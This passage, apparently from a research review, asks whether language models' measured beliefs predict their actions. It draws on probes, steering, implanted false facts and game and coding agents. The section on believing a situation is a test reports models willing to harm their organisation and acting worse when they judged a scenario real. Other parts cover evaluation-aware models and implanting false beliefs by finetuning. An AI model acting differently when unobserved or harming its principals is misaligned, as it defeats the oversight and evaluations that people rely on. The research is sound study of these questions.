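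Without any claim in the prompt, Gemma's typical difference in dominance was 0.45 in favour of the true answer. Mentioning the false answer in a neutral sentence reduced this to 0.34, and asserting it as the answer reduced it to −0.35, so asserting it changed the measure much more than mentioning it did. The sign of the difference usually matched the answer the model then gave. But the model wrote out its reasoning first, and a person reading that text might have predicted the answer just as well. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

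They then added the representation of the unchosen answer to the model's activations at regular intervals during its reasoning. On factual questions, this succeeded in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and on which answer they amplified. But a case counted as a success if the scores behind the two answers shifted at all in the intended direction, which would happen by chance half the time. A fall in the probability of "Nissan" from 90% to 88% would count, even though the model would still usually answer "Nissan". These percentages are not comparable with the 3.6% and 20.8% that Okcu and colleagues report, which count actual changes of move.

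It is also unclear whether the edit changed a belief. Representing Fiat is different from representing the claim that Fiat made this car, so strengthening the representation of Fiat might make the word "Fiat" more likely to appear without changing what the model represents as true. The researchers could test this by asking which country the car's maker comes from, a question that depends on the same belief but has a different answer. If the model had come to believe that Fiat made the car, it should answer "Italy".

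### Detecting an error and getting the answer wrong

A probe can also detect something that a model's stated confidence misses and still fail to predict what the model does. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Llama and Qwen models multi-step arithmetic problems. In some conversations, they replaced the model's answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, such as the sum of two numbers that should have been multiplied, and had the model continue from there.

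Linear probes distinguished the altered conversations from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model settings. They also detected types of error they hadn't been trained on, with an AUROC of at least 0.91. When asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave extreme values, and their error rate was about the same at both extremes. The probes therefore provided information about the error that the stated confidence didn't.

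But the same probes couldn't predict which altered conversations would end in a wrong answer to a problem the model otherwise got right. Their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance. Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing without saying. They claim only that the information is decodable, not that the models use it or ignore it.

The prediction might also fail for a simpler reason. The researchers trained the probes to separate altered conversations from unaltered ones, but the second test used only altered ones. If a model's activations reflect each error about equally strongly, the probe's score will be high for all of them and can't show which ones the model will recover from. The models also solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems, and the errors lowered their accuracy by only 4 to 8 percentage points, which suggests that the errors caused few failures for the probes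 to predict.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can fail to use information it has. In trials where a model gave the wrong value out of about 50 possibilities, a probe on its final layer identified the right one 73.9% of the time. The probe was predicting the same value the model had to output. But it was trained on the correct answers to extract this value, and the model may have had no comparable way to extract it.

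### Why the settings give different results

The readings differ in how much more the model must compute to get from the belief to the action. In the Fiat example, the researchers amplified a representation of the answer itself. An agent in a grid has to combine its position with the layout and the goal to choose a move, so it can make a mistake even if it knows exactly where it is. The arithmetic probe shows that an earlier number is wrong, but not what the number should have been. To act on that information, a model would have to solve the step again, which these small models often couldn't do.

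Readings taken close to the output are likely to predict it well, but they are also the hardest to distinguish from the decision itself. A reading of a position or a blocked path is better evidence of belief if it predicts different moves when the model's goal changes. Researchers could test this by editing gpt-oss-20b's representation of its position, then telling it to reach a target in one run and to stay away from it in another. If the edit changed a belief, the model should act as though it were in the new position in both runs, and its moves should usually differ between them.

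## Changing a belief and watching the behaviour

Most of the experiments so far measured beliefs that models already had. Researchers can also implant a new belief in a model, usually a false one, and check whether its behaviour changes to match. An implanted belief is a proposition that researchers get a model to treat as true, through training or the prompt.

Suppose researchers train a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, then ask both this model and the original to write software for an oven. If only the trained model sets the temperature to 450°F, a cue in the wording, like "urgent" in the patient files, can't explain the difference, because both models received the same request. Using a false belief also makes the test more informative, because an observer who knew only how people really bake cakes would wrongly predict 350°F.

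Training could still change an action without changing a belief. A model trained on many recipes that call for 450°F might write "450" in a recipe just because that number was common in its training text. Researchers therefore look for effects on answers only distantly related to that text. If the model also gives a higher estimate of what bakeries spend on oven maintenance, repetition becomes a less plausible explanation.

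### Synthetic document finetuning

Finetuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of text. In synthetic document finetuning, which Rowan Wang and colleagues described in 2025, the text consists of invented documents that treat a false fact as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the following version:

1. They start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including background and consequences.
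2. A language model lists types of document that could mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks. It then proposes specific documents of each type, writes them and revises them.
3. The researchers put a short marker before each document and mix 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They train the model to predict the text of this mixture, except for the markers.

The description matters because the documents have to agree on the false fact's many consequences, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. Models sometimes mentioned the implanted fact when answering questions that had little to do with it, and the markers and web pages limit this.

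Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others were false versions of earlier events or subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The egregious ones, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, contradicted basic knowledge.

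The researchers compared finetuning with two other methods. In one, they placed the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts before each conversation. The other was mechanistic editing, which directly changes the weights that link a subject to a particular claim.

### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how much an implanted fact works like ordinary knowledge. They assess it by generality (whether the model uses the fact in related tasks), robustness (whether it keeps to the fact when challenged) and internal representation (whether the model's activations for the fact resemble those for true statements).

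To test generality, they gave the models downstream tasks where the fact was relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked about the fact's consequences, such as safety rules in commercial kitchens, and for rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Mechanistic editing mostly failed, but prompted and finetuned models used the implanted facts at high rates in downstream tasks, unless the facts were egregious. The facts also affected these models' answers to the more indirect questions.

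One implanted fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to improve a failing trading algorithm, the finetuned model cited the fictional researcher behind this discovery and built the supposed effect into its code.

Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. The researchers left out ambiguous responses, so the rates can overstate how often a model uses a fact. If 30 of 100 responses fitted the false fact, 10 fitted the true one and 60 were ambiguous, the rate would be 75%.

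To test robustness, the researchers told models that they had just been finetuned on something false, asked them to find errors in text that stated the fact, or had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Finetuned models stuck to most of the facts, though less reliably to the egregious ones, while prompted models often gave them up. Letting a finetuned Qwen3 32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens made little difference.

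Evidence from a tool had a stronger effect. When a simulated web search returned an account of the true fact, finetuned models became much less likely to affirm the false one. But the original model stopped affirming true facts about as readily when the search returned a false account. A belief measured before an agent searches the web may therefore be a poor predictor of what the agent does afterwards.

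To test how the model represented the implanted facts internally, the researchers trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about other subjects. They counted an implanted fact as believed when the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Prompting and finetuning both produced this reversal for most kinds of fact, but not for the most egregious ones.

A stricter test used probes trained to separate implanted false facts from true ones in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false fact also doesn't necessarily show that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes seem to have relied partly on how unusual a claim was.

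The three tests give conflicting results for prompted models. These models used the implanted facts in ordinary tasks, and the standard probe classified the facts as true, but the models often abandoned them when challenged. Someone who relied only on the challenge would have wrongly predicted that the models wouldn't use the facts in those tasks.

### Agreement on average and agreement fact by fact

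On average, the measures of finetuned models agree fairly well, since egregiously false facts tend to score worst on all of them. But models that answer direct questions about equally well can differ greatly in how they use a fact. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of the original description instead of varied documents, the models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tests of generality.

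The measures can also give conflicting results for a single fact. The model trained on the inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

A more demanding test would check whether the facts with the highest measured belief are also the ones a model uses most. Slocum and colleagues don't report this comparison. For individual facts, they tested whether plausibility before training predicted the results after finetuning. They measured plausibility as the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in two-option questions. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests (r² near 0.6). The original model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted the results less well.

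An answer-token probability helped predict later behaviour because it predicted how readily training would change the model. This result doesn't show whether a belief measured after training predicts how the model acts on it.

Plausibility could also inflate the correlation in the missing comparison. Suppose a model affirms 12 egregious facts about 20% of the time and uses them in about 20% of tasks, and both figures are about 90% for 12 plausible facts. The correlation across all 24 facts would be close to 1, even if measured belief didn't help predict use within either group. The belief measure would have incremental validity only if it improved on predictions made from plausibility alone.

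### Facts placed in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a separate training run for each fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a tagged section of its prompt. They finetuned Qwen3-8B mainly on documents about many false facts, each document preceded by a tag containing its fact. They then used the finetuned model as an ordinary chat model, with new facts in the tag.

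The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that use the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. A response that begins "According to the facts provided" counts as a failure, even if it then uses the fact. On simple questions about new facts, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

The first 100 facts produced nearly three quarters of this rise. Because the training documents weren't about the test facts, the model must have learned a general way of treating whatever the tag contained. However, the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On facts from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

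Sutradhar and Roger used harder tests on a model trained on about 1,000 facts. One test fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The model had to estimate the capital's height above sea level and, as a downstream task, plan a trip to Canada's capital that took account of the altitude. On estimates and questions about consequences, it did nearly as well as models each finetuned on a single fact, except for facts about recent events. On downstream tasks, it cited the prompt much more often than those models did.

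The model was also less likely than separately finetuned models to keep asserting a false fact when challenged. In a test with 80 facts, it still asserted the false fact after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

Separate finetuning also made models give a higher probability to invented things, such as the "Ondari River", being real. This probability averaged 0.8% for the original model, 34% for models finetuned on a single fact and 12% for the model with the tag. Training a model to believe one falsehood may therefore also make it more credulous, so researchers don't know everything that the training changed.

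### Looking for disbelief in the activations

A model might act on a false fact while still representing it as false. To check this, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they would make the model more likely to output. At each token, Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten words expressed falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

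At the end of the tag, the original model's average count was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. For the model trained to use the tag, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so the lens showed almost no difference between false and true facts.

This result is consistent with belief, but it would also occur if the model had learned not to assess what was in the tag. When the researchers put false statements in the prompt without a tag, the trained models' count rose to between 0.31 and 0.34, but it was at most 0.01 when the same statements were in the tag. The models therefore seem to have been responding to the tag.

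Unlike Slocum and colleagues, Sutradhar and Roger compared a belief measure with behaviour fact by fact. They tested whether two rebuttals were more likely to make the model abandon facts with more signs of disbelief. For the finetuned model, the rank correlation between signs of disbelief and holding the fact was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.26), so the measure had no detectable predictive value. After a further stage of training, the correlation was −0.37 (−0.53 to −0.16), a moderate relationship in the expected direction.

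The second result is hard to interpret because the researchers applied the lens while the model was writing its answer. If the answer openly expressed doubt, the lens may have detected words that the model was about to write. The researchers also measured what the model said about the fact, not whether it used the fact in a downstream task.

### Following an instruction or playing a role

A model could treat the tag as an instruction to answer as if its contents were true. Qwen3.6-27B, the largest model that Sutradhar and Roger tested, seems to do this. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on new facts about 90% of the time, but it acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Anyone who knew the tag's contents could predict most of the model's responses, whether or not the model believed those contents.

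A model that doesn't mention the tag doesn't necessarily believe it either. In one response that the judge counted as belief, the tag contained the false claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015. The model was asked to answer "based on this account", and its reasoning referred to "the given account" before using the date. It could have answered that way without believing the claim.

Slocum and colleagues tried to separate belief from pretence by telling the original model to pretend that a false fact was true. It kept up the pretence well on direct questions but poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. In another test, where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it used the false fact much less often than the finetuned model did, at least for subtle falsehoods and false versions of past events. This resembles the actor who treats his wine as poisoned on stage but not when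 something real depends on it.

Training a model to pretend also has different effects from training it on documents. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents that each began with a warning that the contents were false, and the models still came to affirm most of the facts. But when the training conversations included an instruction to pretend, the models stopped affirming the facts once the researchers removed the instruction. Document training therefore changed how the models behaved outside any assigned role, which is good evidence that they weren't just pretending to believe the more plausible facts.

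It can also be hard to tell whether a prompt has changed a model's belief or only given it a role to play. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, studied this because a deception detector needs test cases in which researchers know what the model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to convince it otherwise, but not when the prompt told it to pretend to be Qwen. In a set of elaborate fictional scenarios, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself, while the fictional scenarios mostly didn't.

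Some researchers now think that implanting a belief in a model doesn't avoid the problem of working out what the model believes, although they had hoped it would. They still have to check whether the training worked, using much the same methods as for any other belief. If a finetuned model fails to use a fact, it may believe the fact but not act on it, or it may never have acquired the belief.

### Training against the measure

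Sutradhar and Roger also tried to stop the model from citing its prompt by using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. They rewarded a response if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag or prompt, even in the model's reasoning. This criterion is almost exactly their definition of the belief rate.

Suppose a model acts on a fact in 80 of 100 responses and cites the tag in 40 of those. Its belief rate, the share of responses that act on the fact without citing the tag, is 40%. If reinforcement learning only teaches it to leave out 30 of the citations, the belief rate rises to 70%, even though the model acts on the fact just as often and what it treats as true may not have changed.

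The researchers' early attempts show that the measure can fail badly under this pressure. In one run, the belief rate reached 1.0, but the model had almost stopped reasoning before it answered. With an earlier reward that gave credit for indirect references to the prompt, the model acted on the facts 95% of the time, but on direct questions it cited the prompt in 78% to 93% of those responses.

In the final version, reinforcement learning made the model hold to the fact after two rebuttals more often, in 55% of conversations rather than 47%. The reward didn't directly target this outcome, so the increase, though small, is better evidence of a change in belief than a higher belief rate would be. The model did slightly worse on adversarial questions that assumed the true fact. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the training may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing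 what it believed.

The Jacobian lens is more independent because it played no part in the reward. If researchers rewarded models for low lens readings, those readings would become suspect for the same reason.

### When behaviour defines the belief

Sutradhar and Roger say that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does. Slocum and colleagues count performance on downstream tasks as part of belief depth. Under either definition, claiming that belief predicts performance on those tasks would be circular, because the performance is part of what the researchers measured.

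The definitions may still be reasonable. Smith and colleagues, much like interpretationists, hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict the system's behaviour. But as with credences inferred from bets, researchers have to infer the belief from some behaviour and use it to predict other behaviour. If a model uses the 450°F temperature in a recipe, they could predict that it will set an oven controller to 450°F. If they instead counted both as signs of belief and reported that the two agree, they would describe the model's consistency without predicting anything new.

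Judging a response can introduce the same circularity. A model might say that cakes bake at 450°F when asked directly, then use that temperature when asked to write a recipe. The researchers would treat the answer as a report of belief and the recipe as an action, although both are text that states a temperature. Smith and colleagues point out that there is no clear distinction between acting and speaking when a model is in ordinary conversation, so if two of its statements contradict each other, it is unclear which one reveals a belief. They suggest studying coding agents and other systems whose actions can contradict what they say.

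## Evidence from multi-step agents and why there is so little of it

Agents that play a game or do a job over many steps can take actions that contradict what they say. But few researchers record an agent's beliefs along the way, and those who do mostly check whether the beliefs are true or change sensibly with new evidence. Only a handful check whether the beliefs predict what the agent does next, and nearly all of those researchers use games.

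### Suspicions and votes in Mafia

The most direct test uses the party game Mafia, in which a few players secretly belong to the Mafia and the rest try to identify them and vote them out. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) had seven language-model agents play it. After each public message, a program copied every surviving agent's conversation and, in the copy, asked the agent which players it suspected and what roles it thought they had. The questions and answers never entered the conversations the agents used to play.

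In 30 games between DeepSeek agents, players outside the Mafia voted for the player they had just ranked as most suspicious in 176 of 204 votes (86%). Random voting would have matched the ranking 23.5% of the time. Votes matched the ranking in 28 of 47 cases (60%) in a smaller batch of DeepSeek games, and in 452 of 456 (99%) for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini's votes were the easiest to predict, although its judgments of roles were the least accurate. When it stated at least 80% confidence in a player's role, it was right 49% of the time, compared with 58% and 61% in the two DeepSeek batches.

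Random voting is a weak baseline, because the players discuss their suspicions before they vote. In one game that Karpov and colleagues describe in detail, five of the six voters chose a player called Gray, whom others had criticised during the discussion. Someone who predicted from the discussion that everyone would vote for Gray would have been right about five of the six votes without asking any agent what it believed. The 86% therefore shows that the agents' reported beliefs predict their votes, but it doesn't test whether those reports improve on predictions made from the discussion alone.

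The ranking question also closely resembles the vote. Bailey, one of the agents that voted for Gray, had ranked Gray as its top suspect while reporting with 75% confidence that Gray was an innocent villager. Its ranking predicted its vote, but its reported belief about Gray's role did not. Gray voted for Bailey just after reporting that Bailey was a villager and that another player, Logan, belonged to the Mafia.

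### Moves that require a calculation

In other games, the agent has to work out what its belief implies. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, each player puts in one coin and receives one card. If the opponent then bets a second coin, the pot holds three coins and calling costs one, so a player with the middle card should call if the chance that the opponent has the lowest card is above 25%. A model that puts this chance at 40% and folds gives up an expected 0.6 coins by its own estimate.

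Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, made this kind of comparison in five small games, including Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice. They collected nearly 1.2 million decisions from Qwen2.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Mistral Nemo 12B. For each decision, the model chose a move and, in a separate query that didn't reveal the move, gave probabilities for what the opponent was hiding. The researchers then calculated which moves were best under those probabilities, assuming near-optimal play for the rest of the game.

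Depending on the model, between 39% and 53% of moves were best given the model's stated belief, while random moves would have been best about 36% to 38% of the time. In 10 of the 38 match-ups where good play required different moves in different situations, the model's move never varied with the situation, so it could agree with the stated belief only by chance. In match-ups where the model's moves mostly did vary with the situation, agreement exceeded chance by 19 percentage points for Qwen and 17 for Mistral, but was 4 points below chance for OLMo.

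So Qwen's and Mistral's stated beliefs were related to their moves, but only weakly. The true relationship could be stronger, because a model might have assumed a different opponent in each query. The belief prompt described an opponent that plays without exploitable mistakes, while the action prompt didn't describe the opponent. Kingston and colleagues regard this as the main alternative explanation for the low agreement.

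*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) added probes to the comparison. In one game, the model and an opponent repeatedly chose A or B, and the model had to infer how often the opponent chose each. The researchers decoded an estimate of this frequency from the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, then calculated which move would be best if the estimate was right. That move would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

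The probe result may not show that the models ignored what they believed. The researchers trained the probes on the opponents' true strategies, and for this quantity, a simple predictor that used only the visible history did nearly as well as the probe. Counting the opponent's past moves gives a decent estimate of what it will do next. The decoded estimate may therefore show how well a model could have played with the information in its prompt, whether or not the model had formed the same estimate. The models' verbal reports followed the same pattern, which is better evidence of a gap between belief and action because the models produced those estimates themselves.

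Sobotka and colleagues also steered the models towards believing that the opponent had a different strategy. In about 70% of trials (chance is 50%), this moved the models' choices towards the ones they made against an opponent who really had that strategy. In a larger version of Kuhn poker, steering gpt-oss-20b towards believing that its opponent held a stronger card worked about half the time, no better than chance.

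### A hidden royal piece

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) used a chess variant in which each side has a hidden royal piece, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's. During the game, either side can secretly transfer royal status to another of its pieces. On each turn, the model gave a move and its probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Across two batches of games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured a piece 62 times after stating a probability above 50% that it was the royal one, and it was right once.

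This result concerns accuracy. Other models did better on small samples, from 2 of 14 for GPT-5 mini to 4 of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pieces that a player can capture are also less likely than others to be the one the opponent is hiding, so even random guesses among capturable pieces would have a low success rate. Joshi found that once the rules no longer revealed the answer, no method reliably beat giving every piece the same probability, even with full access to the game state. Gemini's mistake was to present the piece's location as known when there was hardly any way to work it out.

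The 62 captures can't show whether the model's beliefs guided its choice of piece, because they leave out the occasions when it suspected a piece and left it alone. Joshi came closer to testing this by checking whether the captured piece was among those the model had listed as candidates. This was true of 24 of 91 captures (26%), compared with about 29% expected by chance. The sample is hard to interpret, because Joshi describes it as captures where the model named at least two candidates, then says that 17 of the 24 had only one candidate.

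The model's stated belief did not help predict which piece it would take, even though it wrote both the belief and the move in the same response. But players also capture pieces to weaken the opponent or escape a threat, and a belief about which piece is royal may not matter for those captures. A better test is whether the model takes a piece it rates as probably royal when it can, because doing so should win the game.

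### Updating, thoughts and other people's beliefs

Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, compared 1,084 beliefs that Llama 3.1 70B stated in two-player poker with probabilities from a program that updated by Bayes' rule as the opponent acted. The model's revisions were three to six times too large and had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the correct ones. It also gave weak hands a probability of 17% when the program gave them 66%.

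These comparisons don't show how the model bet, because they compare one set of beliefs with another. A player whose estimates jump around could still bet in line with each new estimate, or could ignore the estimates and bet according to how strong its own cards are. The errors may also be specific to the game and the measure. When Sobotka and colleagues decoded the same model's beliefs in their repeated game, the early revisions were about the right size and the later ones were too small.

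Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, also studied belief updating in agents that do household chores in a text simulation. They collected 100 cases in which an agent ignored what it had just observed, for example by continuing to look for a knife after seeing one on a table. To measure the agent's belief, they added a yes-or-no question about the ignored fact to its history and compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no". The agents tended to form a false belief after acting and to keep it after seeing the evidence against it. This is partly because the researchers chose cases in which the agent's reasoning overlooked the evidence.

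The researchers checked the measure against the agent's next written thought in another 100 cases. The two agreed 96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% when it implied "yes". But a written thought is another report of belief. If an agent wrote that it still needed to find a knife and then picked up the knife on the table, a measure that matched the thought would pass this check even though it would have predicted the wrong action.

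In a further experiment, the researchers added a description of the true state of the house to the agents' histories. This corrected the measured beliefs and made the agents more successful, which suggests that the missing information had hindered them. The result doesn't show that the measured beliefs control the agents' actions, because a sentence giving the knife's location can guide the next step directly.

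*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with actions task by task, but the beliefs belonged to fictional characters. A model had to give a character a certain belief by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, to make Ava wrongly believe that a coffee machine was in the kitchen, the model could let her see the machine there, send her out and then move the machine. In the matched version, the model read a story in which the goal had already been reached and answered questions about where things were and who believed what.

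Slater and colleagues compared models' answers with their actions on 440 tasks involving false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 69% of the tasks whose questions it had answered wrongly and 48% of those whose questions it had answered correctly. For GPT-5, the figures were 27% and 18%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 completed 74 tasks after getting at least one of the matching questions wrong, perhaps by finding routes to the goal that were simpler than the events in the story. A question that shows what a weaker model can do may be of little use for judging a stronger one.

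### Believing that the situation is a test

An agent's belief that it is being tested could affect nearly everything it does in an experiment. Anthropic's 2025 report on agentic misalignment, partly reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), described experiments in which models worked with considerable autonomy and met obstacles to their goals. Models from every major provider that Anthropic tested were sometimes willing to harm the organisation they worked for or the people in it, but Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

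In one version, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. The model behaved harmfully much more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. Hardly any other study has shown that a verbal report helps predict a serious action in a fairly realistic setting.

But the report and the action came from the same run, and the researchers didn't choose which runs would have which belief. When the model examines the scenario closely, it may both notice signs of a test and think harder about the damage it could do. The stated belief would then predict restraint without causing it. The model might also decide to hold back first and then mention a possible test as a justification.

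Steering can help separate these explanations. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to write code in a particular style when it was being tested. When they steered its activations away from recognising a test, it behaved more as it did in ordinary use, even if the prompt clearly indicated a test. This shows that an internal state related to being tested can control behaviour, at least when the model has been trained to respond to tests and the behaviour is harmless.

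Anthropic used a similar method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no such special training. Suppressing representations related to recognising a test made misaligned behaviour more common in some evaluations. This makes it more plausible that the model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour, but the suppressed representations may also carry other information, such as how suspicious or unusual a request looks.

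An agent's belief that it is being tested also limits what other experiments can show. If an agent is careful in a simulated office because it thinks nobody will really be hurt or helped, its other beliefs may predict its actions there but not in a real office. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that models may recognise that the tasks are an evaluation, though they saw no sign that this had changed the results.

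### Why there are so few studies

One reason researchers give for the lack of evidence is that most studies check a model's confidence against the truth. Joshi points out that when a model answers a question and says how sure it is, there is no separate action to compare its confidence with. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 120 papers and found that researchers had developed their methods almost entirely for single questions. There was almost no work on agents before 2024. Even when researchers measure an agent's confidence at many steps, they usually want to know whether it predicts success. Lin and colleagues tested this with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, and the models' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a forecast based only on the step number.

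Agent benchmarks have the opposite gap, because they record what the agent achieved but seldom what it believed. Joshi and Kingston et al. both make this complaint. In one of Joshi's games, Gemini gave a 70% probability to the royal piece being on one square, 20% to a second, and none to a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won, because that was the royal piece. A benchmark that recorded only the result would count this as a success without recording the mistaken belief.

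Most researchers also can't see the activations of the strongest models, because the companies that sell access to models such as GPT-5 don't provide them. Sobotka and colleagues chose open models for this reason. Outside researchers can still ask closed models for verbal reports, so the lack of access explains the shortage of probe studies better than the shortage of studies in general. What outsiders know about decoded beliefs therefore comes from open models, which may act on their beliefs less reliably than the strongest models do.

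Evidence is probably also scarce because researchers don't know the agents' preferences, although this is an inference from the settings they choose. Games come with payoffs, and Kingston and colleagues say they used games because they could calculate a reference for every decision. This is rarely possible in ordinary work. A coding agent that is 80% confident in its repair could reasonably submit it or test it first, depending on how bad it thinks a faulty repair would be.

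Asking an agent for its beliefs can also change what it does next. Joshi notes that asking for a belief and a move together may affect the move, while asking separately measures the belief in a different context from the one that produced the move. Karpov and colleagues compared 120 games in which they questioned copies of the agents with 120 in which they asked nothing. The Mafia won 84 games with questioning and 89 without, a difference well within chance. Since the answers never reached the players, the comparison mainly checks that the software kept the questioning separate from the game. It doesn't show that an agent would play the same way if the questions appeared in its own conversation.

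Repeated questioning also adds several requests per agent after every message, and the answers may be unstable. When Karpov and colleagues asked for the top suspect five times at each of nine points, 42 of the 90 pairs of answers disagreed, though none of the disagreements came from the three points during discussion or voting. Long games can also make reports harder to obtain. In Joshi's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable move and belief in 86% of its responses during its first 25 turns and 48% during the next 25. Researchers describe all these difficulties, but it is again an inference that they discourage people from attempting such studies.

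A last likely cause, also inferred, is that the number of relevant beliefs grows quickly with the length and variety of a task. A player in Kuhn poker has to consider two possible cards, and the grid-world agent described earlier could be in only 142 states. A coding agent may depend on beliefs about which function is faulty, whether the existing tests cover it, which other programs use it and what the user would accept. Testing 20 such beliefs at each of 50 steps would take 1,000 questions, and the belief that explains a bad decision might still not be among them. The household study avoided this problem because its researchers wrote each question after finding the fact the agent had overlooked.

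Even a complete set of answers may not be enough to predict a decision about the whole task. Lin and colleagues show that confidence can be well calibrated at every step and still not reveal how likely the task is to succeed. Suppose an agent is 80% confident in each of two steps, and each step succeeds 80% of the time. Both succeed 64% of the time if failures are independent, 80% if they always occur together and 60% if they never do. If the agent asks for help whenever its chance of finishing the task is below 70%, an observer can't tell from its confidence in the separate steps whether it will ask.

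## How to design a study of predictive validity

Researchers can make many of the obstacles to studying agents manageable by choosing one belief and one decision from ordinary work. Suppose a coding agent has written a patch to fix a fault in a program, and can either run the program's automatic tests or submit the patch untested. Researchers would measure whether the agent believes the patch has a bug, and use that to predict whether it runs the tests.

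Coding agents already face this choice. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes agents that may run checks of their own choosing or submit without checking the behaviour they were asked to fix. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes running every test as too resource-intensive to be practical for large programs. It runs only the tests that a change affects, which reduces the number of tests by 47% to 99%.

### The decision and its threshold

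Suppose a run of the suite costs 5 units, and the tests always catch a bug that would otherwise cost 60. If p is the agent's credence that the patch has a bug, testing costs 5 and submitting has an expected cost of 60p. The agent should test when

60p > 5, that is, when p > 1/12.

If the penalty for a bug is only 10 units, the threshold rises to 1/2. An agent with a 30% credence that there is a bug should therefore test when the penalty is 60 and submit when it is 10.

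Real tests miss some bugs, which raises the threshold. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B's patch passed a test that the agent had chosen to run. In about half of them, the agent had run the file containing the hidden tests used to judge the patch, yet 28% of those patches still failed. If half the patches were faulty before testing, a 28% failure rate after passing would mean the tests caught only about 61% of the faults. The threshold would then rise from 8% to 14% for a bug with a penalty of 60, and from 50% to 82% for a bug with a penalty of 10.

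Researchers can make the simple calculation exact by defining a bug as a failure of at least one test in a fixed suite, then charging the agent 5 units to run that suite. They also need to tell the agent that it will be charged nothing more for a bug it catches, for instance because an engineer will repair it. Otherwise the agent's choice would also depend on whether it believed it could repair the bug itself. An agent that expected to repair only half the bugs it caught would have a threshold of 1/6. Once the patch is finished, the agent should be able to read files but not run code, because running code would let it test the patch for free.

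### Fixing the question and the prediction in advance

"The patch has a bug" could mean that it fails a test, or that it contains a flaw that no test covers. An agent may have a different credence in each, so the researchers should commit to one proposition, that the current patch fails at least one test in the suite. They should also settle on the wording of the question and when to ask it.

The wording of the prompt can substantially change a model's estimate of its own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 write patches for 100 programming tasks, then had separate copies of each model estimate the chance that its patches were correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of its patches worked. When the prompt told it to look for bugs before answering, its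 estimates fell by 11 to 12 percentage points. A fall of that size can reverse the predicted action if a bug would do enough harm that an agent should submit a patch at 95% confidence but test it first at 83%.

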